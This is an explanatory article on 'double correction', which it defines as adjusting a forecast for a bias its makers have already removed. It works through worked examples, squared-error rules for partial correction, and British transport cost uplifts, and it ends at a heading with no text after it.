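# Double correction: adjusting forecasts whose makers have already adjusted for a known bias

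## What a double correction is

A double correction is an adjustment to a forecast for an error that the forecasters have already corrected, wholly or in part. It can happen wherever people measure the accuracy of past forecasts and use the results to improve new ones, as planners do with construction budgets and analysts do with election polls. Either adjustment may be sensible alone, but together they can overshoot the outcome and leave an error in the opposite direction.

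In an invented example, a panel forecasts every autumn what percentage of a hospital's beds patients will occupy in January, and for several years its forecasts have been about 10 points too low. This year the panel's members read a published review of this record. Their usual method gives 62%, so they add 10 points and publish 72%. The hospital's manager has read the same review, so she adds another 10 points and hires staff for 82%. In January patients fill 72% of the beds, which makes the panel's forecast correct and the manager's 10 points too high.

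The *signed error* of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. The panel's old forecasts had signed errors of about +10, and the manager's forecast has one of −10. *Bias* is the average signed error over many forecasts of the same kind. It is an average because a single miss may be bad luck, whereas a bias recurs. A *correction* is a change that someone other than the forecaster makes to a forecast because of past errors. An *uplift* is a correction that adds a percentage to an estimate, as is usual for building costs. An *embedded adjustment* is a change that forecasters have already made to their own numbers because of past misses. The panel made an embedded adjustment of 10 points, which removed the bias, so the manager's further 10 points were a double correction.

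Correcting forecasts for known bias is accepted practice and sometimes compulsory. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to raise estimates of cost and duration, and lower estimates of benefits, by percentages based on the average errors of past forecasts.

### Why publicity matters

Users estimate a correction from old forecasts, because only those have outcomes to compare with, and then apply it to a new forecast. The *publicity date*, the date from which one could expect forecasters to know of their bias, may fall between the old forecasts and the new one. If it does, the user is assuming that the forecasters learned nothing from the news. That assumption may be right, but the user cannot test it with the old errors, however many there are, because the forecasters made all of them without knowing of the bias.

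Weather forecasting has a mechanical version of this problem. A weather service runs a simulation of the atmosphere and then corrects the output statistically, using an archive of past forecasts and observations. According to *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review of these methods, they usually rest on the assumption that the pattern of errors stays much the same over time. An upgrade to the simulation breaks that assumption, and the corrections often perform worse for a while afterwards. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes a German case in which researchers trained correction methods for wind gusts on forecasts from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on forecasts from 2016 to 2023. The first major update to the underlying model came in 2017. According to the paper, corrections learned on earlier versions may not improve the current version's forecasts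 as much.

Weather services can remedy this by running the new version of the simulation on old weather and measuring its errors afresh, though this takes a lot of computing time. This doesn't work with human forecasters, because someone who knows how last year turned out cannot go back and forecast it in ignorance. The other option, which weather services also use, is to estimate the correction again from recent cases only. With human forecasters whose outcomes arrive once a year, the user will have almost no such cases for a long time after the publicity date.

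Finance offers an unusually well-measured case of how much people change once a pattern in their behaviour becomes public. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, by McLean and Pontiff, examined 97 characteristics of companies that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the studies' original samples. Returns were 26% lower than that between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. They treat that as a minimum, since some traders will have seen the research before it appeared in a journal. They could reject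 both the hypothesis that publication changed nothing and the hypothesis that the patterns vanished.

So publicity changed behaviour but fell well short of erasing the pattern. The 26% decline before publication matters as much. When researchers search data for striking patterns, some of those they find are partly due to chance, and that part fades even if nobody learns anything. Similarly, a user who measures a panel's bias from the misses that made the news may overestimate the bias, and so overcorrect the forecasts even if the panel has not changed.

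The percentages do not carry over to forecasters. Investors earn money by removing a mispricing, while forecasters may have little to gain from being right. But a small panel of forecasters can read one review and change its numbers the same week. Before-and-after comparisons also pick up other changes. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) puts the median return on such patterns at about 0.48% a month across all stocks up to 2005, compared with about 0.07% among large companies since then. It attributes the fall partly to publication and partly to the market pricing large companies' shares more efficiently to begin with.

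### Four states of the forecaster

Forecasters who learn of a bias may not adjust for it, or may adjust too little, by the right amount or too much. The psychologists Wilson and Brekke found all four outcomes in a 1994 survey of experiments that warned people about a biasing influence (quoted at length in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010). In one of their cases, on priming, people tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would if an experimenter has brought the idea of kindness to mind. If they notice that the idea got there for arbitrary reasons, they often rate the stranger as *less* kind.

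This is evidence that overshooting is possible, but little more. People in a priming experiment have to guess how far the prime has moved them, whereas a forecaster who has read that the average miss was 10 points has a figure to work with. That figure should make large overshoots rarer, but it also makes it easy to add the full 10 points when part of the old miss was luck.

To put numbers on the four states, suppose again that the hospital panel's usual method yields a forecast of 62%, that patients fill 72% of the beds, and that the manager adds 10 points whatever the panel has done.

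| State of the panel | Points the panel adds | Published forecast | Signed error | Forecast after the manager's 10 points | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 62 | +10 | 72 | 0 |
| Partial | 4 | 66 | +6 | 76 | −4 |
| Complete | 10 | 72 | 0 | 82 | −10 |
| Excessive | 15 | 77 | −5 | 87 | −15 |

The *absorbed share* is the fraction of the old bias that the forecasters have removed: 40% for the panel that adds 4 points and 150% for the panel that adds 15. When the adjustment is partial, the forecast still needs a correction, but one smaller than the full bias. In the table, the manager's full 10-point correction reduces the miss from 6 points to 4, but if the panel had added 8 points instead of 4, it would have increased the miss from 2 to 8. When the adjustment is complete or excessive, any further correction in the old direction moves the forecast further from the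 outcome. An excessive adjustment needs a correction in the opposite direction.

All of this holds on average. In any one January, a flu epidemic may make a twice-corrected forecast accurate, and the manager may wrongly conclude that her method works. She also can't tell from the published number whether the panel has already adjusted for the bias. A forecast of 72% could be the usual method's unadjusted result, or a result of 62% with 10 points added.

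### Caution is not bias

Some forecasts are deliberately set above or below the middle estimate. A builder who asks for a budget usually wants one that will probably be enough, and planners describe such budgets by their chance of being enough. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* explains that P80 is the cost a project has an 80% chance of not exceeding. It does not mean the estimate plus 20%. P50, the middle estimate, is the cost a project has an even chance of not exceeding. The mean, which is the average over all possible outcomes, often differs from both.

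Suppose a project is equally likely to cost £80 million, £90 million, £100 million, £120 million or £160 million. The middle value, P50, is £100 million. A budget of £120 million is enough in four cases out of five, so P80 is £120 million. The mean is £110 million, because the one very expensive case pulls it up. Real costs have the same lopsided shape. *Cost Contingency*, part of the cost guide from GAO, the US government's audit office, puts the mean of a typical cost distribution between the 55th and 65th percentiles.

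Suppose a user reviews many projects of this kind, all with budgets at P80. The average cost was £110 million and the budget was £120 million, so the average signed error is −£10 million. If she treats that as bias and cuts the next budget to £110 million, it will be enough in only three cases out of five, because she has removed part of the intended safety margin. This is a different mistake from double correction, because the forecasters never adjusted for a past miss. Well-calibrated P50 estimates for the same projects would show an average signed error of +£10 million, because the mean cost is £10 million above the median. The user therefore has to know which point of the distribution the forecasters were aiming at before she can treat an average error as evidence of bias. Labels are of limited help. HM Treasury, for example, defines a "central estimate" as the most likely value, but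 then allows practitioners to use the expected value, which is the mean, instead.

A single figure can contain both a correction for bias and a safety margin. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), guidance for Britain's Department for Transport, raises a £100 million road estimate to £115 million for planners who accept a 50% chance of staying within budget, and to £132 million for those who want an 80% chance. In the £132 million figure, £15 million corrects a bias in the middle estimate and the other £17 million is a margin against overruns.

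Counting how often costs exceed forecasts helps to tell the two apart. Costs should exceed a true P50 in about half of all projects and a true P80 in about a fifth. The Australian Department of Finance applies this kind of test to its own approval process, in which agencies submit a P50 estimate first and a P80 estimate later. The department reasons that if the early estimates were true P50s, they should rise in only half of all projects as the details become clear. They rise more often than that, and the department suspects optimism or poor risk assessment.

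Canada's federal budgets show how hard it can be for outsiders to draw this distinction. The Department of Finance Canada reported in 2006 that the federal balance had come out on average $5.6 billion better than forecast each year since 1997–98. That is a large bias by the definition above, but much of the caution was deliberate. In a discussion of budget forecasts on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canada's parliamentary record, one speaker recalled that the government had chosen to err on the side of caution from the mid-1990s, building contingency reserves of about $3 billion a year into its forecasts, with further allowances for the economy. In *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?*, Mühleisen, Krajnyak and colleagues (2005) also found Canadian projections more cautious than those of other countries, which they attributed partly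 to a volatile economy and an asymmetric deficit target.

The CCPA, a Canadian research institute, told a parliamentary committee that a 2005 review for the finance minister by Tim O'Neill had found "implicit prudence" in the forecasts on top of the explicit reserves. An official who mistook such a forecast for a middle estimate and added a reserve was guarding against the same risk twice. Margins also add up across projects. GAO cites research in which setting every programme's budget at the 80th percentile of its estimated cost put the budget for the whole portfolio above its 95th percentile, because savings on some programmes partly offset overruns on others.

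### The opposite error

A user who understands double correction can make the opposite mistake. When a forecast's makers say they have already adjusted, the user may drop a correction that the forecast still needs. Suppose the hospital's panel says it has taken its past misses into account, but has added only 4 of the 10 points needed. If the manager believes the panel and adds nothing, she will be 6 points short of staff. The panel may be sincere, because people can believe they have allowed for a bias when they have allowed for less than half of it.

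Flyvbjerg warned planners against both correcting too little and correcting twice. He argued that cost overruns on transport projects had stayed high for 70 years with no sign of falling, so planners should lower the uplifts only on firm evidence, or optimism would return. But he accepted that a particular budget might already reflect an advanced risk analysis, and in that case he allowed a smaller uplift "in order to avoid double counting". Even then he wanted proof in the figures, such as a cost per mile visibly higher than in earlier projects of the same type.

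His default of correcting until someone shows that the bias has gone is easy to defend when the evidence is seven decades of overruns, but much harder when it is one or two rounds of forecasts and the forecasters have all read about the bias. This matters for AI because forecasters' underestimates became widely known in July 2022, when the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that professional forecasters had expected a top score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. Anyone who raises a newer AI forecast because of that miss assumes that its makers have not already raised it. That assumption looks doubtful now that the research institute Epoch AI has reported, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, that the median forecasts were mostly close to the outcomes.

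## When a correction helps and when it harms

Let b be the old bias and a the absorbed share, the fraction of b that the forecasters have already removed. Their new forecast still has a bias of (1 − a)b. If a user adds the full b, the bias becomes (1 − a)b − b = −ab. When b is positive, the user is choosing between a forecast that averages (1 − a)b too low and one that averages ab too high.

### The one-half rule

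Statisticians usually score forecasts by squared error. Over many forecasts, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the random misses around it. Adding the same number to every forecast doesn't change the variance, so only the squared bias matters. If the original bias is b and the forecasters have already removed a fraction a of it, the squared bias is (1 − a)²b² without a further correction and a²b² with a full one. Full correction therefore reduces the average squared error by (1 − 2a)b², which is positive only if the forecasters have removed less than half of the bias themselves.

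With an old bias of 10 points, the figures are as follows.

| Absorbed share a | Bias if the user adds nothing | Bias if she adds 10 | Squared bias, adding nothing | Squared bias, adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +7 | −3 | 49 | 9 |
| 0.5 | +5 | −5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.8 | +2 | −8 | 4 | 64 |
| 1.2 | −2 | −12 | 4 | 144 |

In practice the user will not know a. If its expected value is E[a], the expected squared bias is E[a²]b² with the full correction and (1 − 2E[a] + E[a²])b² without it. The E[a²] terms cancel, so the rule becomes that full correction beats none only if E[a] is below one half. For a given E[a], her uncertainty about a doesn't affect the comparison.

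The rule allows only a full correction or none, but a partial correction is usually better. Suppose the hospital manager thinks the panel is equally likely to have ignored its old 10-point bias (a = 0) or to have removed most of it (a = 0.8). E[a] is 0.4, so she should prefer the full correction, with an expected squared bias of 32, to none, with 52. But the bias she expects to remain is (1 − E[a])b, or 6 points. If she adds 6 points, the forecast will be 4 points too low in the first case and 4 too high in the second, for an expected squared bias of 16.

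All of this assumes that a forecast one point too high is as bad as a forecast one point too low. A manager who worries more about having too few staff than too many can add a safety margin separately.

### Allowing for error in the estimated bias

The user doesn't know b either. She estimates it by averaging past errors, and the estimate can be far off if she has only a few. Let s be the standard error of that average, roughly its typical distance from b. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and she averages four of them, s is 10 divided by the square root of 4, or 5 points.

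Suppose she adds a fraction k of her estimate. The estimate equals b plus a sampling error that averages zero and has variance s². Assuming that this sampling error is unrelated to a, the expected squared bias of her corrected forecast is

b² × E[(1 − a − k)²] + k²s².

The first term is smallest when k equals 1 − E[a]. The second term grows with k, because a larger correction carries more of the sampling error into the forecast. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best compromise:

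k = (1 − E[a]) × b²/(b² + s²).

With b = 10, s = 5 and E[a] = 0.6, k is 0.4 × 100/125 = 0.32, so an estimated bias of 10 points justifies a correction of 3.2 points. If a is exactly 0.6, the expected squared bias is 16 with no correction, 3.2 with this partial correction and 61 with full correction. The 61 consists of 36 from overshooting and 25 from sampling error. Sampling error also makes the one-half rule stricter, so full correction beats none only if E[a] is below ½(1 − s²/b²), which here is 0.375.

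The formula uses the true b, but the user has only her estimate, and the square of a noisy estimate is on average too large by s². Here s² is 25, so subtracting it from her squared estimate of 100 lowers k from 0.32 to 0.30. A later section covers how to choose k when E[a] is little better than a guess.

Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tested full and half corrections on forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP. The forecasts came from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects private-sector economists' predictions. For each quarter from 1976, he added the average error over the preceding five or ten years to the new forecast, as a user at the time could have done. This raised the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) by 39% with the five-year average and by 33% with the ten-year one. Adding only half of the average error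 removed most of this damage, but the typical error was still 11% and 9% higher than with no correction.

His explanation is that the bias changed dramatically over time. But data revisions added to the harm in the headline figures, which he got by measuring past errors against revised statistics while trying to predict an early release. When he used early releases throughout, full correction raised the typical error by only 5% and 3%, and half correction by 2% and 1%. No version of the correction made forecasts of the early release more accurate.

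### Biases that change

Henri Theil published the standard method for this kind of correction in 1966, and *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) describes it. Theil split the mean squared error into three parts. Mean bias is the constant shift discussed so far. Regression bias arises when forecasts swing too much or too little, for example when a forecaster overstates both booms and slumps. The rest is random error, which this kind of correction cannot remove. To remove both biases, a user fits a straight line, outcome = β₀ + β₁ × forecast, to past forecasts and outcomes, then puts each new forecast through that equation. Adding b to every forecast is the special case in which β₁ is 1 and β₀ is b.

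The method has a mixed record. In the studies that Blanc reviews, it significantly reduced the squared error of 6,302 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, and cut that of one expert's macroeconomic forecasts by nearly 25%. When applied to a survey of 50 to 60 economic forecasters, it substantially increased the errors for all four variables tested. Blanc calculates that 10 to 20 past forecasts are enough in most cases for the correction to improve accuracy, if forecasts and outcomes follow a normal distribution and the bias stays constant. Annual forecasts take 10 to 20 years to provide that many, and the bias may change in that time as forecasters learn or are replaced.

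Blanc also derives how far forecasters can adjust their numbers before a correction based on their old forecasts stops helping. If the bias is purely a constant shift, that point comes when the forecasters have removed half of it. The one-half rule is therefore a special case of a more general theorem.

A user who keeps re-estimating the bias will eventually notice that it has gone. Suppose she averages the last N errors in the published forecasts, and the forecasters remove their whole bias at once. When n of those N errors come from after the change, her average is b(N − n)/N. The forecasts no longer need any correction, so all of that is excess. With b = 10 and N = 5, she overcorrects by 10 points the first time, then by 8, 6, 4 and 2. (If the forecasters removed only a share a of the bias, the excess is a times as large.)

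This assumes that she learns each outcome before she makes the next correction. If the forecasts are for four years ahead, n stays at zero for the first four annual rounds because no outcomes of the new forecasts are known yet. She adds the full 10 points four times before the average begins to fall, and the double correction lasts eight years instead of five.

One remedy is to give recent errors more weight. When applied to Theil's method, this is called discounted weighted regression. In the simplest version, each error counts half as much as the one after it. The table shows the excess correction, in points, when forecasters have already completely removed a bias of 10 points.

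| Years since the forecasters' adjustment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 errors, outcomes known after 1 year | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 5 errors, outcomes known after 4 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Halving weights, outcomes known after 1 year | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

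Halving the weights makes the estimate noisier, about as uncertain as a plain average of three errors. It also does not help in the first round after the change, or in the first four rounds for a four-year forecast, because every available error predates the change.

Goodwin tested discounting in *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997). He had 100 people extend data series by judgement, then corrected their forecasts with both Theil's original method and the discounted version. Some of the series had a stable pattern and others a changing one. The original method seriously reduced accuracy on some series, and Goodwin warned that under changing conditions it can correct "for biases that no longer apply". It seemed to work best on very noisy series, where it helps to use a long run of past data. The discounted version did well under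 a wide range of conditions and never made the original forecasts significantly worse. According to Blanc, Goodwin proposed choosing the discount rate by trying several on the latest 12 observations and keeping the most accurate. That is reasonable for monthly sales figures, but a user of annual forecasts would need 12 years of them for this step alone.

### When two parties react to the same error

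In the lag calculation, the manager measures the errors in the panel's published forecasts. Suppose instead that she and the panel both correct for the error in the final number, the one she uses for staffing. The panel's usual method gives 62%, nobody adjusts it in the first year, and patients fill 72% of the beds. The final number was 10 points too low, so the panel and the manager each add 10. The next year she staffs for 82%, and patients again fill 72%. This time the number was 10 points too high, so each takes 10 off, and she staffs for 62% again. The error changes sign every year and never shrinks, even though either adjustment would have worked alone.

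If the panel adjusts its forecast by a fraction g₁ of each error, and the manager adjusts her correction by a fraction g₂, the error is multiplied each round by 1 − g₁ − g₂. When the two fractions add up to 1, the error disappears in one round. When the sum is below 1, the error shrinks gradually. Between 1 and 2, it changes sign each round but still shrinks. For example, if both fractions are 0.7, an error of 10 becomes −4 and then 1.6. At exactly 2, the error keeps changing sign and stays the same size, and above 2 it grows. Real outcomes also vary by chance, which makes large fractions worse because both parties respond to each year's luck as well. When the sum is 2, the effects of past luck never fade, and the swings tend to widen.

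The manager can break the cycle by recording the panel's published forecasts separately from her own. If the panel removes its bias and she corrects only for the latest error in its published forecast, she double-corrects only once.

People can also react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public prediction can still be correct when this happens. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains their answer in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If announcing a price P leads to an actual price R(P), the prediction is correct when R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such price exists if R is continuous and bounded.

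For example, suppose farmers plant more when the published price forecast is high, so the actual price is 150 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 100 is correct, because it leads to a price of 100. If a forecaster who doesn't know this publishes 120, the price will be 90. If she corrects fully for each error, she next publishes 90, the price is 105, and her errors run −30, +15, −7.5. The farmers are in effect a second party with a response rate of one half, and the multiplier is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

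To find the correct forecast directly, the forecaster has to know how strongly the farmers will react, including how much they will believe her. Palacio-Vera calls these information requirements stringent. He describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which the price settles after shrinking swings if the public prediction is perfect, but never settles if the prediction is imperfect and people at least partly believe it. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

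Past errors are harder to interpret when decision-makers react to the forecast. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who anticipates their response may do best to publish numbers that look biased, by an amount that depends on how uncertain she is about that response. A user who mistakes this bias for an error and corrects it disrupts the response she had allowed for. Rewarding accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines payment rules under which experts normally do best by reporting what they believe. It finds that when a report can influence the outcome, the report with the highest expected payment is generally not the one the expert would believe after making it.

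### Do people who know of a bias overcorrect?

A user estimating E[a] has to decide whether to give any weight to values above 1. The usual starting point is a set of experiments that Wegener and Petty published in 1995. *Causal uncertainty and correction of judgments* (Vaughn and Weary, 2003) describes the design. People first thought about the weather in tropical holiday spots and then rated the weather in cities of the American Midwest, which tends to look worse after Hawaii. When told to correct for any influence of the holiday spots, but not which way it ran, they adjusted their ratings in the opposite direction to the bias. Wegener and Petty concluded that people correct for the bias they believe they have, whatever its real size. Someone who overestimates a bias will therefore overcorrect for it.

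Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, found signs of such an overshoot. In their study, 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams, by a speaker who had either praised the university or insulted it. Some of the students were told not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them. Among the rest, support for the exams on a standardised scale averaged 0.18 after the likeable speaker and −0.35 after the unpleasant one, a gap of 0.53 in favour of the likeable speaker. Among those given the instruction, the averages were −0.07 and 0.23, a gap of 0.30 in favour of the unpleasant speaker. This implies an absorbed share of about 1.6, but that figure is very rough because each average comes from only about 30 students and the reversal was small compared with the spread of their answers.

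Their second experiment comes closer to a double correction. Some of the 56 students believed that the exams might apply to them the following year, which gave them a reason to read the speech carefully. Without any instruction, these careful readers barely distinguished between the speakers, with average support of 9.00 and 8.43 on a scale from −16 to 16. When the experimenters told careful readers to ignore their feelings about the speaker, the readers corrected anyway. They had no bias left to remove, so the correction created a bias that made the unpleasant speaker the more persuasive of the two. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only about seven students.

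Partway through the same experiment, the University of Michigan's football team beat Ohio State, and the speaker had once worked at Michigan. Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately and found that the instruction to be unbiased no longer had any effect. They suspect that people may not correct for a feeling they consider justified. Forecasters who blame a miss on bad luck could behave the same way, leaving *a* at zero however widely the miss is known.

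People also overshoot when they have to discard information. In a study described in *Overcorrection*, participants compared two job candidates who had the same two positive letters of recommendation. One candidate also had a negative letter, which later proved irrelevant. Participants rated that candidate higher, although the valid evidence for both was identical.

Other experiments found no overshoot. Vaughn and Weary repeated the weather task with 195 students and a milder warning, which asked them to adjust only if they felt that something was influencing them. The warning led to correction mainly among students who often doubted that they understood the causes of events, and even they did not overcorrect compared with 49 students who had never thought about the tropics. *The smell of bias*, which reports three studies of 333 students, found that blunt warnings always led to correction,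 while conditional ones did so only when the source of bias was obvious. The paper deserves little weight, because one of its authors, Diederik Stapel, later admitted to fabricating data in many studies. If the distinction holds, a published table of a panel's misses is closer to a blunt warning than to a conditional one.

The priming reversals in Wilson and Brekke's 1994 survey are weaker evidence of overcorrection than they once seemed. They presuppose that mentioning a trait shifts people's judgement of a stranger. In a classic 1979 experiment, phrases with hostile content shifted such judgements by about 3 points on a 10-point scale. McCarthy and Gervais, with collaborators at 29 laboratories, repeated the experiment with 2,123 people and ran a variant with 2,579 more, but detected no effect, as they report in *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect*. If priming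 does not shift judgements, the reversals are hard to explain as overcorrection. However, these tests covered hostility, not the kindness example that Wilson and Brekke discussed.

So a can probably exceed 1, but the experiments give no useful estimate of how often it does among forecasters, who have published figures to work from. It is reasonable to give some probability to values above 1, but evidence about the particular forecasters should quickly outweigh it. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoting Wilson and Brekke's survey on Econlib, remarked that economists would be more inclined to treat a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as a sign of rationality. His remark has a practical use here because the formula for k depends only on the average of a. If half of a group of forecasters have removed 60% of their old bias and the other half 140%, the average is 100%, so a user who cannot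 tell them apart should add no further correction, even though every forecast is still biased.

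## Finding out what an estimate already contains: contingency and optimism-bias uplifts

To choose a correction, a user needs an estimate of the absorbed share. For some forecasts, she can work out much of it by reading how the makers arrived at the number. Construction estimates usually have layers, and planners usually record what each layer is for. British transport projects are a good example because the government publishes its rules and much of the evidence behind them. Its rules about which layer to correct have also changed over the years, which makes it easy to correct the same bias twice.

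### The layers of a British transport estimate

Planners begin with a *base estimate*, what the project should cost before any allowance for risk. According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), part of Britain's official guidance on appraising transport projects, the base estimate usually combines the most likely quantities with the most likely prices. It should also allow for construction prices rising faster than general inflation.

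If the base estimate is above £5 million in 2010 prices, the planners must also carry out a *quantified risk assessment* (QRA). They list the events that might change the cost, then estimate how much each would add and how likely it is. A simulation typically combines these events at random many times, and the average cost across the runs is the *QRA mean*. In the department's illustration, a scheme has a base estimate of £280,000, a P50 of £312,000, a QRA mean of £320,000 and a P80 of £348,000. The scheme has a 12% chance of staying within the base estimate.

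*Contingency* is money that planners add to the base estimate for risks that may occur. In the illustration, the project could hold £40,000 in contingency, enough to reach the QRA mean, and the organisation running the wider portfolio could hold another £28,000 to reach P80.

An optimism-bias uplift is based on how far similar projects overran their estimates, rather than on what might go wrong with this particular project. The method is called *reference class forecasting*. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how a planner collects at least 20 to 30 past projects of the same type, works out how far each overran its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly. The planner raises it by more if the new project is riskier than the others, and by less if it is safer. The report warns that this adjustment for risk lets optimism back in unless objective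 evidence supports it.

The two methods overlap. Suppose a planner lists bad ground as a risk and includes its expected cost in the QRA. Some past projects also hit bad ground, which added to their overruns. If she calculates an uplift from past projects' overruns above their base estimates, it already covers the average cost of bad ground, along with everything else that went wrong, including problems nobody had listed. If she then adds the uplift to the QRA mean, she counts bad ground twice.

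One project can also have two official costs that include different allowances. The department requires optimism-bias uplifts only in the economic case, the part of a proposal that compares costs with benefits. The financial case, which deals with budgets, uses contingency based on the QRA. Anyone who takes a project's cost from a summary or a news story therefore has to find out which case it comes from.

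### Where the percentages come from

The current uplifts come from the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared. The report updates Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance using an enlarged version of his database, with 977 road projects (up from 172) and 355 rail projects (up from 46). Of these, 202 road projects and 18 rail projects are British. The consultants consider fewer than 20 projects too few for a reference class, so they recommend the international figures for rail.

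For each project, the consultants removed any contingency from the old estimate, divided the actual cost by the remaining figure, and subtracted one, with both costs in real terms. Their overruns therefore measure the increase from the base estimate to the final cost, including the cost of every ordinary risk that materialised.

They report average overruns for three points at which a British project needs approval. The first is the strategic outline business case, when much of the design is still open, and the last is the full business case, before construction.

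| Average overrun above the base estimate | Strategic outline business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 48% | 25% | 22% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |

The median overrun stays at 16% for roads and 19% for rail from the first stage to the last. The consultants suggest that planners anchor on their first figure and adjust it only slightly, and that many risks remain unresolved until construction begins. Only the large overruns shrink at later stages. A rail planner who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would have needed to add 121% to the estimate at the strategic outline stage, but only 60% at the full business case.

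The consultants tell planners to apply all these uplifts to the base estimate and never to a figure that already includes contingency, such as the QRA mean. This follows from how they measured the overruns.

Stripping out contingency removes the adjustments that planners listed separately, but not any they hid in the base estimate, for instance by assuming higher prices after a previous overrun. A planner who expects someone else to add an uplift may also set the base estimate a little low. The road projects date from 1954 to 2019 and the rail projects from 1964 to 2011, so the averages combine estimates from before and after 2004, when the department published its first uplifts. If British planners have become more realistic since then, the averages will overstate the bias that remains.

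### Why guidance gave 3% and the study 22%

The department asked a second group of researchers to check the work. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, found the analysis largely rigorous, but could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They also compared the new averages with the uplifts the department then recommended. For roads at the strategic outline stage, the two were close, at 44% in the guidance and 48% in the analysis. At the full business case, the guidance gave 3% for roads and 4% for rail, while the analysis gave 22% and 30%.

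The reviewers suggest that the 3% and 22% figures differ because they are applied to different estimates. Planners following the guidance added 3% to the QRA mean if they had one, whereas the study's 22% is measured from the base estimate. The QRA mean is typically well above the base estimate, so both percentages could lead to about the same final cost.

The contents page of the Department for Transport's *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs* (2006) lists a section on adjusting "(Risk-Adjusted) Investment Costs" for optimism bias, which suggests that planners were supposed to include risk before adding the uplift.

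If this explanation holds and both percentages are right for the same road projects, the QRA mean at the full business case must be about 18% above the base estimate, because 1.22 divided by 1.03 is 1.18. For rail it must be 25% above. Both gaps are plausible, since the gap in the department's own illustration is 14%. But the same calculation for the outline business case, where the old uplifts were 15% for roads and 18% for rail, gives gaps of only 9% and 13%. The allowance for risk would then roughly double between the outline and full business cases, although one would expect it to shrink as the design settles. Perhaps fewer projects have a QRA at the earlier stage, so planners often added the old uplift to the base estimate.

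Another possibility is that the 3% was taken from the Treasury's table of generic uplifts, and that nobody measured how far road projects exceed their QRA means. The table, reproduced in NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership's *Optimism bias*, gives standard civil engineering a range from 3% to 44%, and the old road uplifts started at 44% and ended at 3%. If nobody made that measurement, the old uplift could have been too small even when applied to the QRA mean, as intended.

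De Reyck and colleagues accept both methods, provided that planners apply an uplift to the same kind of figure it was measured from. They see a case for starting from the QRA mean, because it is usually closer to the final cost than the base estimate is.

Suppose planners mix the methods on a road scheme with a base estimate of £100 million and a QRA mean of £118 million.

| Starting figure | With the 3% uplift | With the 22% uplift |
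|---|---|---|
| Base estimate, £100 million | £103 million | £122 million |
| QRA mean, £118 million | £122 million | £144 million |

Both correct pairings give about £122 million. If that is right on average, a planner who adds 22% to the QRA mean overestimates the cost by £22 million. She has counted the £18 million of listed risks twice and added a 22% uplift on them, which is another £4 million. The opposite mistake, adding 3% to the base estimate, makes the forecast £19 million too low. Either error could change a decision. For example, if the road's benefits are worth £130 million, they exceed a cost of £122 million but not one of £144 million.

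The absorbed share, *a*, describes the same situation. The old bias, measured from the base estimate, is £22 million. The QRA has already removed £18 million of it, so *a* is about 0.8 and the remaining bias is £4 million. Provided that the £122 million is right, the user could calculate *a* from two figures in the same document, without asking whether the planners had learned from past misses.

That proviso is a weak point. De Reyck and colleagues wanted the consultants' uplifts tested on projects that hadn't been used to calculate them. They also asked whether overruns had changed over time, since the study gives only a snapshot.

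The percentages for the early stages deserve extra caution. In six of the study's seven project types, from railways to IT systems, the average overrun is 26 or 27 percentage points higher at the strategic outline stage than at the full business case. At the 80th percentile, the difference is 61 points in all six. Separate samples would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the consultants probably estimated the effect of stage once and added it to every type. The reviewers also found that some of the spreadsheet's values for roads at different stages were identical to 13 decimal places.

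### The rules now in force

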